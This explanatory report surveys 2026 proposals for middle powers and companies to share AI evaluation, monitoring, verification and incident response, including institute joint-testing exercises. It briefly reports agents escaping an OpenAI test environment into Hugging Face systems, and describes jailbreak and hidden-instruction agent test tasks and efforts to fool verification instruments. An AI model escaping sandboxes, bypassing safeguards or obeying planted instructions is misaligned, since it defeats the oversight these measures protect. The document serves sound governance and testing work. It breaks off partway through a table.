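# How Middle Powers and Companies Could Contribute to Shared International AI Safety Operations

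## What shared AI safety operations are and who might take part

Shared AI safety operations are work that several states or companies carry out together to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. This includes testing AI models, monitoring the computers that run them, checking whether developers and governments keep specific commitments, and responding when an AI system causes harm. No standing multinational mission of this kind appears to exist as of late November 2026. Some governments run national institutes that test AI models, developers test their own, and two groups of leaders signed declarations in the autumn of 2026 calling for more joint work, but anything beyond that is still a proposal.

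Much of the discussion is about who would staff, equip and pay for such operations. The United States and China have most of the leading developers, but other states also have things to contribute, as do companies beyond the few that train the most capable models. These states are usually called middle powers, meaning countries other than the United States and China with real technical, financial or diplomatic weight.

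### Frontier models, weights and compute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A model that was at the frontier two years ago usually no longer is. The companies that train frontier models are called frontier developers. In training, a developer runs the model over a very large body of text, code and other data and adjusts the billions of numbers inside it, called weights, until its output improves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model, alter it or remove its safeguards through further training. Nobody can recall the weights once they leave a provider's control, which is an important point in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, a trade-press survey of the governance proposals of 2026.

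Compute is the processing power a developer uses to train a model and then run it for customers. Model weights fit on a few storage drives, but compute at this scale requires thousands of specialised chips, buildings to house them, and a great deal of electricity and cooling. Many plans for outside oversight begin with data centres because they are large and stay in one place, whereas software is easily copied.

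Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, as Biometric Update notes, and the reasons reinforce one another. Training costs large sums before a model earns anything, which favors companies that already own a cloud business or can raise money in very deep capital markets. Those companies build up computing capacity, which attracts engineers, and income from one model helps pay for the next.

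This concentration has practical consequences for everyone else. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users for 18 days. A foreign testing team that relied on ordinary customer access would presumably have lost access too.

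### Four kinds of operation

Evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and how it behaves. The evaluators agree with the developer on the form of access, give the model tasks, score the results and report them. A task might be to find a flaw in software, or to keep following one instruction when a second one conflicts with it. How much the evaluators learn depends heavily on their access. If they can only type questions as a customer would, they see the model with its safeguards on, but if they have a version without safeguards, they can measure its underlying ability. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues, in a paper of 16 November 2026 summarised by Biometric Update, that a risk rating should cover the model as a company will deploy it, with its tools and permissions, and that evaluators should revisit the rating after updates or safeguard failures. He would also require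 evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and to keep confidential any findings that would help an attacker.

Monitoring is continuous observation of AI systems or the computers they run on. It can mean reading the logs of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) or recording a data centre's power use and network traffic. Unlike an evaluation, which ends with a report, monitoring has no natural end and needs people on duty.

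Verification checks whether a party is keeping a specific commitment, so the commitment has to come first. Suppose a developer promises not to train a model above a certain size until outsiders have tested the previous one. Monitoring might show that one of its data centres ran at full load for three months. Inspectors would then have to establish whether the load came from the forbidden training or from customers using an existing model. To do that, they would need a declaration from the developer to compare their findings with, records that nobody has tampered with, and the right to ask questions.

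Incident response means finding, containing and investigating harm that an AI system has caused. Speed matters more than completeness. In practice, the categories overlap. For example, an evaluation became an incident in July 2026, when agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, escaped their test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

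The table sets out roughly what each kind of operation requires.

| Operation | People | Equipment | Access | Legal authority | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | AI researchers; specialists in cyber security, biology, chemistry and nuclear materials | Compute to run the model many times; test software | The model, ideally before release and without its safeguards | A contract with the developer or a law that requires tests; secrecy rules | Salaries and compute for each round of tests |
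| Monitoring | Engineers and analysts on permanent duty | Sensors, logging software, secure links | Data centres or records of AI activity, without interruption | Consent of the host state and the operator; compliance with privacy law | High initial cost, then a steady annual budget |
| Verification | Inspectors, chip and data-centre engineers, lawyers | Tamper-evident instruments; isolated computers for checking records | Sites, records and staff, with protection for unrelated secrets | An agreement that defines the commitment and the right to inspect | Long-term funds that the inspected parties cannot withdraw |
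| Incident response | Cyber emergency teams, forensic investigators, staff of the affected firms | Clean spare computers, forensic tools, backup communications | Affected systems and logs, within hours | Advance permission to work on foreign networks and to share evidence | A reserve ready to spend before anyone settles who pays |

Money can buy most of what is listed in the columns for people and equipment, but only a government can grant legal authority, and it usually does so slowly. In June 2026, Canada and France announced one small piece of that authority, an agreement on the security of information. Once in force, the agreement will make it easier for the two countries to exchange classified material in several fields, including AI and cyber security, according to the Canadian Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Carney deepens partnership with France* (2026). Each such agreement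 joins only two states, so twenty states relying on them alone would need 190. Some of those pairs already have one, but the number helps show why a mixed team of investigators cannot simply assemble on the day of an emergency.

### What middle powers and companies can offer

Middle powers are better described here by what each could contribute to a shared operation than by size or wealth, since they range from Germany to Estonia.

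The United Kingdom has a strong government institute for testing advanced models, the AI Security Institute. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that at the Paris meeting of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed using the institute's expertise internationally. The UK would contribute people and methods, but it would depend on developers, most of them abroad, being willing to hand over their models.

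Canada hosts data centres, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, has announced a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies on the noise, pollution, and water and electricity needs of new ones, according to Global News, a Canadian broadcaster. A host state has authority over the site, which may be enough to let inspectors in, but this does not necessarily let it see what a foreign tenant's chips are computing. The Canadian government is also putting $150 million into the work of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of AI research, on building safer AI. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Solomon cited this sum as proof of leadership when reporters asked him about Canada's international role. Global News puts the government's planned investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, at $1.6 billion, more than ten times as much.

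The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose lithography machines print the circuits of the most advanced chips. The Dutch government therefore has some say over a supply chain that AI developers depend on. Dutch engineers also know the machines, but neither their knowledge nor the government's influence helps to test a finished model.

States with fewer resources take part mainly by helping to write standards. Biometric Update reports that 29 of the 42 national delegations at the June 2026 plenary of the security standards group of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, came from World Bank client countries. Attendance is a weak measure of influence, but it means a shared operation could draw on states beyond the wealthy ones.

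Companies vary just as widely. Frontier developers hold the models, the weights and the logs. Cloud companies own the data centres, security firms employ people who investigate break-ins, and consultancies can lend staff. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for frontier development, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on independent evaluation, and OpenAI issued safety and security proposals, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Each company chose its own terms, and an evaluator that partners with the company it evaluates has to show that it is independent.

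### The joint statement of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a short joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly in New York. They justified it by citing recent cases in which AI systems had got round testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without authorisation.

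They asked companies to develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in every region can draw on scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. They asked UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, for instance in carrying out cyber attacks, that would trigger extra duties or consultations.

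Of the four operations, the leaders were firmest on evaluation. They covered only the reporting side of incident response, deferred verification to an institution that does not exist, and left out continuous monitoring. Although they used the word "mandatory", their request cannot oblige companies to do anything until a legislature acts. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the statement is not binding, creates no UN agency, fixes no thresholds and sets up no compulsory testing regime.

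On the day of the launch, the official text had 22 signatories. One was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and the other 21 were leaders and ministers of 20 countries, because both the president and the prime minister of Finland signed. The list remained open to further leaders. Press counts varied. Karadeglija counted 20 countries, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission, and the Romanian outlet DCNews reported 22 states in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*.

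Which countries did not sign the statement matters more than how many did. The Jakarta Post reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among the signatories, and DCNews adds Italy and Poland. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) observes that the signatories are all arguably middle powers, and that they include democracies such as Australia and non-democracies such as the United Arab Emirates. Chatham House, a London policy institute, considers this a promising sign that such states are building the means to coordinate, but concedes that the statement is "just a call to action".

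The two initiators did not fully agree on what should come next. Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of the UN label. Støre looked to the G7 and the G20 as smaller, more focused forums. DCNews relays both remarks.

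cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports a different kind of objection from Matthias Spielkamp, director of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin. He argued that a worldwide agreement takes years to negotiate while the companies carry on, and that the European Union and the US government could restrain them today by enforcing European law and existing laws against computer intrusion, threatening prison terms or fines in the billions. His point about time is hard to dispute. But his remedy depends on the EU and the US, so it offers little to Kenya or Singapore, which would find it difficult to prosecute a foreign developer.

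### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later, on 9 November 2026, companies signed as well, when a meeting convened by President Emmanuel Macron of France ended with the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. About fifty participants attended, in person or by video. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that, according to the French presidency, the declaration was the first to combine commitments by AI companies with a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models.

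The signatories made three commitments:

- **A common framework for evaluation and risk management.** It is to build on existing mechanisms, including the international network of national AI institutes, and to concentrate on cyber attacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and on loss of control over AI systems. Signatories agreed to publish results that are not sensitive in standard formats and to collect them in a public repository.
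- **Responsibility according to role.** Developers undertook to inform the public about the capabilities, limits and known risks of their systems, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, to build in means of shutting them down, and to strengthen internal oversight. Governments undertook to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.
- **Information sharing and early warning.** Signatories will strengthen the reporting of serious incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

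Six states signed at the launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. So did the heads of ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society organisations (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri). Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish report, attributes this list to the Canadian prime minister's office. All six states except France had also signed in September. Germany, Australia and Singapore had signed in September but were not on the November list.

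Japan appears to have taken part in the launch without signing. Global News named it among the first endorsers, but the Canadian list and the one in BetaKit, a Canadian technology publication, both omit it. The most likely explanation is that attending was confused with signing. ABC Color reports that Japan, the United Kingdom and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, along with the US Treasury secretary, and none of these countries is among the six signatories. According to Libnanews, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi afterwards supported closer exchanges on risk assessment and mentioned the expertise of Japan's AI institute, but also stressed that states could take different approaches to overseeing models.

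Critics focused on enforcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau, director of the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the declaration's content, but that "it will never work" without regulators to follow it up, because voluntary standards had failed before. The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews. BetaKit notes that the US and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not join, and doubts how much the commitments can achieve without them.

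The criticism applies more strongly to some of the three commitments than to others. A public repository of comparable test results could have some effect without any sanction, because customers and journalists would see which developers had published nothing. But a developer's promise to build in a means of shutdown gives little assurance unless someone outside the company is allowed to check that the mechanism exists and works, and the signatories named no one to do so.

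### The UN calendar and the dispute over organisation

Biometric Update reports that the UN General Assembly will hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, meant to build political support for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Britain, which holds the G20 presidency in 2027, also intends to put AI high on the G20's agenda.

On 26 September Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a treaty to the General Assembly, the UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He argued that technical standards and verification need different institutions, and cited the International Telecommunication Union as the model for standards and the IAEA as the model for verification. He also identified the main obstacle, distrust among states competing over the technology, and would therefore begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting.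 By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration by the network Parliamentarians for Global Action in support of negotiations. A convention would still leave open whether countries would recognise one another's evaluations, and whether an international body would have its own powers or leave enforcement to governments.

There are four competing views of who should do the work and how to organise it. The first is to recruit verifiers from states that have no frontier developers. These states have no national champion to protect, so the inspected parties would have less reason to fear espionage by a rival. The second is to leave staff and secrets with the national AI institutes, which would cooperate through common methods and shared results, without an international corps. The third is for the middle powers to pool their money, talent and compute first, so that they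 can negotiate with the frontier states and companies from a position of some strength. The fourth is for the frontier states and companies to lead, because they have the models, most of the expertise and the ability to switch a system off.

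## The case for verifiers from states without frontier developers

Suppose the United States and China agreed to cap the computing power that a company may use to train a new model. Each government would want proof that the other's companies were complying, which would require on-site inspections. An inspector whose own country has a frontier developer might be lenient with that developer, or might use a visit to a competitor's data centre to learn how the competitor trains its models. Supporters argue that recruiting inspectors from countries without a frontier developer would reduce both risks.

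*AI needs trust*, published on 28 September 2026 by the Lowy Institute, a policy institute in Sydney, makes this argument most fully. According to the article, no company or country wants to slow down alone, so a slowdown requires an agreement. But a government that cannot check whether the other signatories are complying has an incentive to assume the worst and cheat as well. Australia could help with the checking because it has no lab to favour and no frontier programme that stolen secrets could improve.

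The argument about favouritism is stronger than the argument about theft, because a developer that is far behind may gain more from a rival's training methods than one that is nearly level. Australia has domestic models in development, but the Lowy Institute describes them as far behind the frontier. Canada would have more trouble making the same case because its government plans to invest in Cohere.

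Australia's work on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is also a precedent for a state without nuclear weapons getting a treaty adopted and helping to build the system for verifying it. In 1996 the negotiations stalled because they required consensus, which let a single state block the text. Australia took the draft directly to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it, and now hosts 21 of the treaty's monitoring facilities. But Australia could not make the nuclear powers bind themselves. The United States and China never ratified the treaty, and it has not entered into force.

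### The Australian proposal

The Lowy Institute wants the Australian government to fund a research programme on AI verification, a much more modest step than creating a corps of inspectors. Two Australian bodies have relevant experience but currently have no link to each other. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office handles the country's nuclear, chemical and test-ban obligations, and develops verification techniques with universities and national research organisations. The Australian AI Safety Institute, which the government announced in December 2025 with $29.9 million over four years, has contacts with frontier developers and its foreign counterparts. However, it is an advisory body with no AI-specific law behind it and no explicit mandate for verification. Under the proposal, the two bodies would jointly set the programme's research agenda, and universities, start-ups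 and data-centre operators could take part.

Researchers would also need working data centres to test their methods in. Australia has 160, with 90 more in development. The government could support pilots in which operators volunteer to install verification instruments and give researchers access. Operators of new sites could include the instruments in their designs. One candidate is power monitoring, which may help distinguish training from other computing.

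A volunteer has little reason to hide anything, so a successful pilot would show only that an instrument works on an honest operator. The researchers would need a second team to try to fool the instrument, as a dishonest operator might. The safeguards office seems well suited to this task because its staff already think about how states might evade inspection.

### Who would employ the inspectors and who would act

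The proposal does not specify what kind of institution would use the results. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes one possibility in detail, an International AI Agency with its own auditors. Like the IAEA, the agency would set safety standards, check compliance with them, and promote research and wider access to the technology. It would monitor individual companies and computing facilities, whereas some rival proposals would have an international body certify whole countries.

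The checking would be remote at first. Belfield, discussing regulation within a single country, describes sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not respond in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Later, governments could admit the agency's auditors to data centres to run tests and check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features.

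Governments would handle enforcement. The agency would decide whether to certify a country's regulation based on the auditors' reports, and under a separate agreement, exporting countries would not supply advanced chips to any country without certification. This could put significant pressure on a middle power that wanted a large new data centre. It would put much less pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of the advanced chips, and China already faces American export controls.

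*Who watches the watchers* analyzes 128 arms-control agreements and finds that monitoring powers and compliance burdens increased together, while the power to contest findings lagged behind. It warns that an "IAEA for AI" could repeat this pattern, leaving the Global South with the burden but little of the authority. Hiring inspectors from these countries would not change that unless their governments also had a say in what happens after a finding.

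Belfield's mechanism does not require auditors from any particular country, but his suggestion that the United States and its allies train frontier models together in a public-private partnership could disqualify some of them. An ally that joined would have a stake in a frontier programme, so its inspectors would lose the detachment that the Lowy Institute claims for Australia.

The more recent *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Uppsala University, 2026) proposes a new international inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which fields about 100 international civil servants. The new inspectorate's staff would monitor power-grid data, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, and would visit the most important sites routinely and whenever the data looked odd.

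Unusual computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that in past regimes, challenge inspections have gone unused when a great power backed the suspected violator. The automatic trigger would especially help small countries, which may have no frontier company to protect but often have a large interest in staying on good terms with Washington or Beijing. The design does not specify who would impose consequences after inspectors confirmed a breach.

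By contrast, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would let an international network of national AI institutes pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Any training above a compute threshold would require audits of the model, information security and the company's governance, all overseen by the network. Australia's institute has far less authority today, even within Australia.

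All these designs assume that an auditor has something definite to check. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published in the law and security journal Just Security, defends that assumption by arguing that the development and deployment of frontier AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify, report and independently audit. The emphasis on independent audit puts this model closer to the Australian argument than to one in which rivals inspect each other. But independence from a company is a weaker condition than the Lowy Institute's, since an American auditor with no ties to OpenAI would be independent of the company and might still not satisfy the Chinese government.

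### Impartiality and balance

A government might trust an inspection because it is impartial, meaning that the inspector has no stake in the result, or because it is balanced, meaning that the opposed parties are both present and each relies on its own people. Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 relied on balance, so nobody needed to believe that any inspector was neutral. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

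Past treaties have used both mutual inspection and inspection by an institution, in different settings. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, and an institution supplied the inspectors in 4.9%. In treaties among many states, an institution supplied them in 47.4% of cases. The researchers suggest that two countries can arrange to inspect each other, but hundreds of mutual inspections are hard to coordinate, and a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

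These figures are good evidence for an international inspectorate if many states join a treaty. They are weaker evidence for recruiting inspectors from states without frontier developers, because the categories are based on who sends or employs the inspectors, not on their nationality. An international inspectorate could hire Americans and Chinese as well as Australians.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a plan that relies entirely on the United States and China to check each other, with no third party involved. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question employees, examine the hardware, and read but not alter internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use. If either government refused or withdrew access, the other could respond with export controls or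 sabotage.

The drawback is that each side would see most of the other's secrets. AI Frontiers accepts this because states can already steal them through bribed employees or cyber attacks. That may be partly true, but an owner still loses more by handing over a secret than by risking its theft. The Australian argument has an advantage here, since a company would probably prefer to show its training records to someone who cannot use them, provided that person does not pass the information on.

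Australia's alliance with the United States makes that proviso a problem. The Lowy Institute concedes that Beijing and Washington are unlikely to see Australia as equally neutral. Having no frontier developer removes a commercial interest in the secrets but not a strategic one, so a Chinese official could still suspect that Australia would pass them to the United States, with which it shares intelligence.

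In reply, the Lowy Institute presents Australia as one credible contributor to a multilateral body, so that nobody has to trust Australia alone. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* also holds that governance of the most dangerous systems must extend beyond a single democratic coalition. This answer is sensible, but it changes the argument. If the body needs members that China trusts to offset members that the United States trusts, it also relies on balance, but between friends of the two powers rather than the powers themselves.

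War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* combines the two kinds of trust more deliberately. In its example, the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size. A secretariat that both countries govern receives a narrow set of records on chip use and compares them with chip inventories. If something looks wrong, it asks for managed access, meaning inspection under limits that protect unrelated secrets. The two governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and on its consequences. Joint control of the secretariat provides the balance, and its staff could still come from countries with no stake in the result.

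The inspected country would also be able to check what the secretariat had collected, kept and disclosed, so it would not have to rely on an inspector's promise to ignore everything else. War on the Rocks acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this can work against a hostile state. Even innocuous records may reveal a lot when combined with satellite images or hiring data, or when analysed years later with better AI. The inspectors' nationality would matter less if the controls worked, but until they do, I expect both governments to care about it a great deal.

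### Finding people who understand frontier training

A country with no frontier developer may also have few people who know how frontier training works. The best place to learn is inside the companies, whose salaries are hard to match. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier development may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The Australian institute's budget is about $7.5 million a year, presumably in Australian dollars. Even if that were in US dollars, it would pay for only about fifteen such engineers at the bottom of the range, or two at the top, and hiring fifteen would leave nothing for computers.

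But having a domestic frontier industry does not guarantee that a government has much expertise either. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, cites a count of 59 notable AI models released by American developers in 2025 and only one by a British developer. Yet the main US government testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while the UK's institute has nearly $90 million. In China, some agencies that oversee AI lack technical capacity, and many of the most capable experts work in private research institutes with no power to demand access to models. The British example suggests that a middle power can build a strong testing body if it is willing to pay for one.

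Some of the work is also less specialised than frontier research. An inspector who counts chips or looks for tampering needs to know about data centres, but not how to train a model. According to AI Frontiers, inspectors would probably rely heavily on logs that companies already keep, and use AI agents to search them for possible violations. It is harder to judge whether a particular experiment breaks a ban on improving certain capabilities, because permitted and forbidden work use the same chips and much of the same code.

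An inspectorate would probably have to hire people who had worked at frontier developers. Some of them would still own shares in their old company or hope to return to it, which weakens the claim that they have no stake in the result. Rules on shareholdings and a waiting period before returning to industry would help, but would also make the job less attractive. A fixed limit on service is not an easy remedy either, because the OPCW already loses experienced staff under its seven-year cap. The inspectorate would have to keep retraining those who remained, since AI capabilities change within 6 to 24 months and inspection methods would have to change with them.

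### Having something to verify

Inspectors will have nothing to verify unless someone accepts a commitment. The most concrete result of the September 2026 meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi was a channel for reporting AI incidents, and Delo points out that no US federal law requires developers to tell the government about such incidents. Chatham House considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for both countries at present. The United States prefers to shield its industry from regulation, and China cannot accept provisions that give third parties, including Australian inspectors as much as American ones, access to confidential weights and training processes.

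War on the Rocks adds that verification cannot give a country an interest in restraint if it has none. A country that expects a lasting advantage from being first has no reason to let others monitor its progress.

Supporters reply that governments also avoid commitments because they cannot verify compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that many possible agreements could apparently be verified without speculative technology, some of them with existing hardware alone. Others would require major investment in new infrastructure, which is an argument for starting before there is a treaty. Some of the companies that would be inspected also want the tools. According to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, and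 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message.

Better verification tools may still not be enough to secure an agreement. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but according to War on the Rocks, both figures were political judgments about how much doubt to accept. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not cover underground tests.

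Middle powers could give verifiers some work without waiting for Washington and Beijing. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate article in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that these countries make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and independent audits. Australia could also use instruments from its pilots to enforce any rules it sets for data centres on its territory. These uses make the research programme a reasonable investment even if no treaty follows, whereas a standing corps of inspectors would be hard to justify before any government had agreed to let it in.

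## The case for cooperation between national institutes without a common staff

National AI institutes already test models, and they began without a treaty. Supporters of cooperation without a common staff want to build on that work. Each state would keep its own testers, secrets and laws, so no government would have to admit foreign inspectors. The institutes would agree on how to test models and then compare their results.

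*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes what governments and developers could gain from cooperation. If ten countries each defined safety by their own metrics, a developer would have to prove a system's safety ten times. With shared definitions, governments could measure safety the same way and still set their own limits, as they do for cars and aircraft. The institutes could also divide up research that each would otherwise pay for separately.

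Governments would not have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which is probably the hardest question for them to settle. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advises the institutes to leave that decision out of their joint work because it depends more on values than on evidence.

### From pairs of institutes to a network of ten

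The institutes first cooperated in pairs. In April 2024 the United States and the United Kingdom agreed to work together on safety tests, and the UK also formed partnerships with Canada and France. In May, at a summit in Seoul, the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. Kenya joined without having signed the network's founding statement. Germany and Italy signed it but did not become members in their own right. The members first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

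According to CSIS, the network's founding statement set no specific goals and listed only activities that cooperation "may include", such as sharing information and developing tests together. Adan, Guest and Araujo found no formal rules for admitting members or making decisions, and considered the network a gathering of organisations rather than an organisation itself.

The network's purpose has since narrowed. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes this as a move away from "safety". Late that year the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's post *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* presents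 the change as a new focus on the science behind evaluation.

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed principles in February 2026, including that evaluators should decide what they are measuring before they start and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. These are modest points, and the US government had its own reasons for supporting them. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI, which is part of NIST, participates to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's narrower purpose may have helped to keep the United States in the network, since a government can agree on how to report a margin of error without accepting anyone else's safety policy.

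### What the institutes learned by testing together

The US, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot exercise in November 2024, and the network ran two larger ones in 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* quotes the main lesson of the earlier rounds, that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". This is a serious problem for institutes that want to work separately and compare results. If a British and a Japanese team give the same model different scores, the model may behave differently in English and Japanese, or one team may have changed a setting.

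In February 2025 the institutes examined whether a model's safeguards work equally well in ten languages. They used human translators and software to translate English prompts into nine other languages, including French, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Singapore's institute gave the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models whose weights anyone can download. A third model marked each answer as acceptable or unacceptable, and speakers of each language at the institutes then marked the answers themselves.

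In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), human markers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaks, and markers accepted only about half of at least one model's answers to jailbreak prompts in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. Privacy safeguards, however, were weaker in English than in several other languages.

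The judge's errors were about as large as the differences the institutes wanted to measure. It disagreed with the human markers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. An institute that relied on the judge alone could have mistaken a marking error for a weak safeguard, or overlooked a real weakness.

The judge was most often wrong when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a lock of hair belonging to a named person. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, while the human marker rejected it because the details would help the user go ahead.

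Canada's institute, which handled Cantonese, found a problem caused by differences in law rather than translation. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. But the Canadian markers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright expired in 2016, so there was nothing wrong with the request. If every state keeps its own law, two institutes can correctly give the same answer different marks, and they need to record which law they applied before they compare totals.

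The July 2025 exercise moved from testing conversation to testing agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the part on cyber security (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

For the first part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were openly malicious requests that a safe agent would refuse. In others, the request was harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send money or private data to a stranger. A third group looked harmless but contained a trap, such as a password among the messages the user wanted to post.

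The larger of the two agents passed an average of about 46% of the tasks and the smaller one about 23%. The pass rate mixes safety with competence, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless task or by using a tool incorrectly. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks went wrong in execution. A more capable agent could therefore score better without being any more cautious. Two models acted as judges this time, and on average they disagreed with the human markers on about 23% and 28% of tasks.

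In the cyber part, teams from the UK, Australia and the EU first ran the same tests with the same settings to check that their systems matched. Each team then varied something different. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Faults in the test computers turned up in 13 to 40% of the tasks the agents failed, which may have made the agents look less capable than they were.

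The tests gave conflicting results on the effect of temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. One of the two models in the cyber tests became less accurate as the temperature rose, while the other hardly changed. South Korea tried eleven temperatures in the fraud and leakage tests, with five runs at each, and found no significant difference. The institutes therefore cannot assume that one shared temperature will be fair to every model, and they advise trying several on a few tasks before the full test.

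The scores are mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced these models many times. The errors in the tests are still relevant, and a single institute would have struggled to find several of them.

### How the institutes divided the work

The fullest record of who did what comes from the July 2025 exercise. The United States did not take part.

| Member | Fraud and leaks of information | Cyber security |
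|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led this part, ran the main tests, wrote the marking guide | No recorded role |
| United Kingdom | No recorded role | Led this part, ran tests |
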